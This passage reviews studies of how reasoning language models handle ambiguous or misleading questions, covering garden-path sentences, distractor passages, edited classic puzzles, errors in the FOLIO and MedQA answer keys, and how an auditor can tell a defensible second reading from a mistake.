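Marjanović and colleagues tested ambiguous wording more directly with garden-path sentences, such as "While the secretary typed the memo neared completion." Most readers first assume the secretary typed the memo, then reach "neared" and have to start again. The control sentence, "The memo neared completion while the secretary typed," puts the same words in a clearer order. After each sentence, R1 had to say whether the secretary typed the memo. The correct answer in both cases is "not necessarily."

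Across 114 such pairs, R1's traces were typically 200 to 300 tokens longer for the garden-path version. The researchers also tested 48 pairs built on sentences like "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did", which sounds acceptable but makes no coherent comparison. These sentences added more than 1,000 tokens to the traces on average.

Confusing wording does make R1 reason for longer, but the study measured length, not accuracy. R1 also reasoned at great length about control sentences, which had nothing confusing in them. In one control trace, it repeatedly reconsidered whether the verb had an object. Its traces were longer for items that people found harder, and the correlation between trace length and human accuracy was about as strong for control sentences (−0.60) as for garden-path sentences (−0.54). Some of the extra length may therefore reflect general difficulty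 more than a second reading.

Garden-path sentences also reverse the order of events the hypothesis describes, because the first reading is wrong and a solver who never looks for another will get the question wrong.

The sentences come from *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), which did measure accuracy. People saw each sentence one word at a time and had five seconds to answer. On questions about the tempting misreading, they were right 37% of the time. The best model, o1-preview, averaged 78%.

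The scoring makes those figures hard to interpret. One sentence is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", and the question is whether the man hunted the deer. Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate answer is "not necessarily", but they counted "no" as right and "yes" as wrong. Someone who says "yes" may have misread the grammar, or may have read it correctly and judged that the man was probably hunting the deer that ran away. The human results suggest that people made this judgment fairly often, because replacing the deer with a child, an unlikely target for a hunter, raised accuracy more than putting the words in a clearer order did.

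### An irrelevant passage

An extra passage can mislead a model without making any sentence ambiguous. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and made a second version of each by adding a passage, typically 37 words long, that looks relevant but does not affect the answer. Thirty-eight models answered each version several times. Adding the passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from about 59% to 46%.

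| Type of model | Number | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, passage added | Loss (points) | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that the ability to reason gives no protection, because the reasoning models' losses in points were not statistically distinguishable from the other models' losses. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, shows that the reasoning models had more right answers to lose and lost a smaller share of them. They did no worse than the other models on either measure, though they should have if reasoning at length made models especially likely to follow a stray idea.

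The added passage also hardly changed the number of reasoning tokens, whereas considering extra readings should have increased it. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the final answer followed from the stated reasoning about as often with the passage (85%) as without it (86%). Most likely, the passage distracted the models into setting the problem up wrongly near the start, and they then reasoned consistently from that mistake. This could happen even if they considered only one reading. However, nobody interrupted the models to check their answers partway through, so some may have reached the right answer and then abandoned it.

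Models that reason by default changed their answers between runs slightly more often when the passage was present, which is the only sign of wavering, and a faint one. Models with no reasoning mode tended to repeat the same answer.

Akimitsu releases the problems only on request, to keep them out of training data, which makes it hard for others to check that the passages are irrelevant. If a careful economist could reasonably think a passage changes the problem, a model that used it would have found a second reading rather than made a mistake.

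### Famous puzzles made easy

A model may also answer a different question from the one asked because the wording is familiar. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) created "unpuzzles" by slightly editing 97 well-known puzzles so that their answers became obvious.

In one original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some ingenuity. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, which leaves all the chameleons maroon.

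OpenAI's o1 solved 87% of the original puzzles but only 60% of the unpuzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 94% and 63%. On the chameleon unpuzzle, o1 gave the right answer, but it did so by working through the original's proof and finding that the contradiction no longer appeared.

Four people then checked the solutions for material that belonged to the original puzzle. They found it in 32 of o1's 39 wrong answers and 30 of Gemini's 36. In 22 of o1's wrong answers, the solution was almost identical to the original puzzle's solution.

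The model mistakes the question for a familiar one and seldom considers that it might be a different one. Malek and colleagues describe this as a tendency to "overthink" easy problems, but it is nearly the opposite of considering too many readings. The two are easy to confuse if one sees only the long solution and the wrong answer.

To check that the wording was the cause, the researchers rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in a new setting but kept the logic the same. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams.

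| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |

Every model did better in the new setting, which supports the idea that they were recalling the originals, but the gains were modest. R1 gained six points, or about four questions, and still missed more than a quarter of a set whose answers were meant to be obvious. Perhaps the new settings were still recognisable. A model might also treat the changed number as a mistake, because the question seems too easy for anyone to ask, and answer the puzzle the person seems to have meant. That would be a real second reading, though an unhelpful one, and the annotators' labels would not distinguish it from recall.

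### Wrong answers in a logic dataset

All these experiments depend on the researchers knowing the right answer, but the answer keys in published datasets are sometimes wrong. FOLIO is a widely used logic dataset in which each story comes with conclusions that the solver must label true, false or uncertain. It also includes a translation of every story and conclusion into formal logic. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers trained in logic check 275 entries (73 stories and 202 conclusions).

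The reviewers found that 42.5% of the formal translations were wrong. Each translation covers a story of about six sentences, and one bad sentence makes the whole translation wrong. The labels, which are the answers a model has to match, were much more reliable, and the reviewers corrected them for only 17 conclusions, or 8.4%.

Brunello and colleagues then had three models translate the entries into logic and scored the results against both the old and the corrected translations. Accuracy was 11 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected ones. *HyperLogic* attributes the difference to "corrected labels", but the models only wrote formulas and did not answer FOLIO's questions.

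The wrong labels still affect scores for answering the questions, since a solver that made no mistakes would have scored 91.6% against the old labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 84.5% and 86% on 200 FOLIO questions in *HyperLogic*'s comparison of benchmarks. If 8.4% of those labels were also wrong, they could account for more than half of the three models' apparent errors. That would also help explain why the models' scores are so close on FOLIO but 32 points apart on *HyperLogic*'s own problems.

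Another 17.8% of the entries were ambiguous, with more than one defensible translation. The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, shows how often the models matched the corrected translation on those entries.

| Model | Old translations | Corrected, all entries | Corrected, unambiguous | Corrected, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 82.7% | 35% |
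| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 65.0% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 69.0% | 27% |

The drop on ambiguous entries is very large. Part of it may come from length, since a six-sentence story has more places where it can be ambiguous and where a model can make a mistake. The scoring also accepts only one translation per entry, so a model that chose another defensible one got no credit. GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, dropped as much as the others, so the drop can happen without a long reasoning trace.

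### Flawed questions among a model's errors

Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, gave o1 the 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the MedQA test set, which come from practice material for the US medical licensing examination. The model missed 63, and the researchers looked up each of these on the website it had come from.

Fourteen of the questions depended on a picture that MedQA had left out. Another 12 were ambiguous, and the websites had since reworded them. One of the ambiguous questions describes a three-month-old with a heart murmur and asks which abnormality is associated with the cause. The answer key gives a chromosome deletion, but the mother's drinking during pregnancy would also fit. The revised question adds that the baby's muscles go into spasm when someone takes her blood pressure, which points to the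 deletion.

That left 37 errors, which Liu and colleagues sorted into four groups:

- In 11, o1 gave too much weight to a minor detail and too little to an important one.
- In 11, it chose the wrong treatment or misunderstood how a drug works.
- In nine, it failed to connect findings with the underlying disease, or skipped a diagnostic step.
- In six, it misapplied a principle of ethics or statistics.

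None of the categories covers considering too many interpretations. One covers the reverse, settling on an answer before exploring the alternatives, which accounts for one error by o1, three by R1 and three by o3-mini on the same 37 questions. The two coders built their categories from what they read, so they could have added one for considering too many interpretations if they had seen it often. But o1's full chain of thought is private, so they may not have seen every interpretation it considered.

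The researchers probably also missed some flawed questions. They counted a question as ambiguous only if the website had reworded it, so any ambiguous questions the website had not yet fixed are still among the 37. They also looked up only the questions that o1 got wrong. If o1 often gave the answer in the key on ambiguous questions too, then flaws are common throughout MedQA and explain less about the errors than the count of 26 flawed questions out of 63 suggests.

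Neither o1 nor o3-mini identified a problem with any of the 26 flawed questions. The later GPT-5.2 Pro identified five missing pictures and one ambiguity.

### Telling a defensible reading from an error

Suppose a model chooses an option that the key marks wrong and justifies it in its trace with a second reading of the question. An auditor can start by writing out each reading precisely and working out the answer it leads to. Often the answer is the same. Brunello and colleagues treat "some pets are not mammals" as ambiguous, because the plural may mean at least one pet or at least two, but few conclusions would depend on the difference. If every reading leads to the keyed answer, the model has made an ordinary mistake.

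If the readings lead to different answers, the auditor has to look for something in the question that rules one of them out, such as another sentence, the directions or the format. On the invented item about job applicants, the single-answer format and the LSAT's ban on superfluous assumptions rule out the readings that make B true. If nothing clearly rules out the second answer, the question is at fault. This was true of the original MedQA question about the baby, so its editors had to add a fact.

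The same reading of a sentence can be defensible in one test and an error in another. "An organization is non-profit if it has a charitable mission" might give one sufficient condition or define the term. Brunello and colleagues accept both readings of sentences like this, but on the LSAT, treating a sufficient condition as a necessary one is a standard trap. The two trained reviewers who checked FOLIO disagreed in 10% of cases about whether an entry was ambiguous, before discussing their decisions. *HyperLogic* avoids much of the problem by having an expert clarify or exclude ambiguous questions before any model is tested.

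The auditor must also check that the model used the defensible reading, because it may have reached the same option through a faulty deduction, which would still be an error.

Without such an audit, the test for over-exploration can give the wrong result. A model might reach the keyed answer, notice a second reading that fits the question equally well, and switch. All four claims of the hypothesis would then be true of that run, even though the model reasoned well throughout. A wrong key is worse, because a model that corrects its own early mistake will appear to have abandoned the right answer, and interrupting it before the correction would raise its score while leaving the mistake in place.
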